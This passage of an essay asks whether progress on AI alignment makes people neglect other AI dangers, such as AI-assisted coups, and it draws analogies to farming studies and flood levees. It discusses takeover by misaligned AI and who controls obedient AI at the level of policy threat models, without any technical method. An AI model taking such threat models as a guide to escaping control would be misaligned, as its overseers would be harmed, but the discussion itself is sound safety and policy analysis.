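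One explanation is that worry drives people to act, and the first action relieves the worry even if it removes little of the danger. For example, after passing a law that requires alignment tests, members of a parliament might feel less urgency about AI, although the law would do nothing to stop a general from using an obedient system in a coup.

The farming studies can't show that farmers took fewer other precautions because their worry was relieved too early. Farmers with grain storage may need less insurance because they can wait for a better price, and money spent on storage can't be spent on irrigation. People who take one useful step also sometimes become more willing to take another, perhaps because they start to think of themselves as careful. In 2019, Maki and colleagues combined experiments on environmental behaviour and found that encouraging one action slightly increased people's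 intentions to take others, but had an average effect close to zero on what they did.

Alignment might produce a weaker bias than farming does, because different people work on different AI risks. When an engineer finishes an alignment method, an official who screens orders for dangerous DNA does not worry less. The bias seems more likely in a prime minister's office or a newspaper, where the same few people decide how much attention AI as a whole deserves.

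### Building behind the levee

Flood defences can make people complacent on a larger scale. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that levees, the banks that keep a river off the surrounding land, can encourage people to build there. Levees stop small floods, so the land looks safe and its value rises. When a flood eventually overtops the levee, it destroys much more than it would have before the levee was built.

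After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, for example, the US government planned new levees. Its engineers justified the cost by counting expected benefits, about four-fifths of which came from new building that the levees would allow. Developers built tens of thousands of homes in the protected areas. When levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, much of the city flooded and more than a thousand people died in the disaster.

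A levee can still be worth having. If 1,000 homes flood once every 20 years on average, that is an average of 50 flooded homes a year. A levee that fails only once every 200 years reduces the average to five. The town could grow to 5,000 homes behind the levee and still average only 25 a year. At 10,000 homes the average would be back to 50, but all the damage would come in rare disasters that each flood ten times as many homes as the old floods did.

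It is often unclear how much of the development the levee caused, because people have other reasons to live near rivers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking*, mention that the search for fertile fields often leads people to flood plains. Governments also prefer to protect places that are already growing, so some of the homes would have been built anyway. The levee's effect probably varies greatly with planning rules and the price of land elsewhere.

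People put more property behind a levee because it does protect them, much as they take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A levee can also make them forget that larger floods are possible. Both effects concern flooding, the danger the levee was built to prevent. The closest parallel in AI is a government that puts a well-tested model in charge of its power stations and later finds that the tests missed a fault. The error about unrelated problems would be like residents no longer preparing for earthquakes because the levee had held.

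A less direct resemblance may matter more. A town full of new homes can't easily give up its levee or move away. Similarly, a country that trusted obedient AI enough to replace its soldiers and tax officials with it would lose the people who could refuse orders. If it then discovered that the person giving the orders was dangerous, it would find it hard to bring those people back.

None of this research involved AI, but an experiment could test the error directly. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of officials that scientists had found a reliable way to make AI obey its operators. The other half would read equally good news about a cancer drug, to control for mood. Both groups would then estimate the chances of an AI-assisted coup, an engineered pandemic and a takeover by misaligned AI. It would be reasonable for the first group to give a lower estimate for the takeover.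 But if they also gave much lower estimates for the coup, and couldn't explain why obedience would prevent one, they would be making the error. A second version could list the other dangers beside the good news to see whether that reduced the error.

### Waiting for alignment

The opposite fear is that people neglect other dangers because alignment is not solved. The forum essay *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* raises the concern that people who fear an AI catastrophe see alignment as so urgent and so close to impossible that nothing else seems worth doing. It describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would turn out well by default. Whenever he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99 per cent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 per cent.

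A 1 per cent chance of an enormous loss is still serious. But the same reasoning applies to a 1 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship, so it can't show that alignment deserves all the effort. The essay does not assume that alignment is easy, and its author agreed with a commenter that only a minority expect it to turn out well by default. The author still thought that people should give that possibility some weight and put some of their effort into how society would control and secure AI that worked as intended.

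Focusing on alignment can also make other dangers worse. People who think that only aligning the first superintelligence matters may be tempted to want one careful project to win the race, and then to trust the winners. According to the essay, this thinking led to the founding of OpenAI. Such a project might lower the risk of misalignment, but it would also give a few people control of the world's most powerful technology. Measures against coups would have to begin before the project succeeded, when asking for them might seem disloyal or premature.

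Another commenter replied that AI would eventually have to care about people for their own sake, since nobody would have a selfish reason to keep them alive once their work was worthless. The author answered that even then, somebody would have to decide whose interests the AI served and who could overrule it. Both agreed that safety was "necessary but not sufficient". They differed more over timing, as the commenter was thinking about a world that AI already ran, while the author was worried about wars and power struggles on the way there.

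Staff numbers are a rough measure of whether alignment is crowding out other work. In a 2025 analysis of the growth of the AI safety field, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical share rose from a quarter to nearly half while models were becoming better behaved. The field does not appear to have ignored other work or relaxed as alignment improved.

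However, the categories don't match the dangers very well. Some technical researchers work on preventing misuse, and many policy specialists want rules that would prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. The count also leaves out most of the people who protect computers, guard against epidemics or defend elections, because they don't think of themselves as working on AI safety. A better count would group projects by the catastrophe they were meant to prevent, and would include governments and companies as well as charities. It would also show how much of the money would still be useful if every AI obeyed its operator.

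Even an accurate count would not show how people should divide their effort. Ten more lawyers might do a lot to stop a leader from taking personal command of an army's AI, while ten more alignment researchers might make little difference in a field that already had hundreds, or the reverse might be true. People can prepare for several dangers without first agreeing on how to divide their effort. For example, a government buying AI for its army can test whether the system obeys orders and, in the same contract, require that no single person can change whose orders it obeys.
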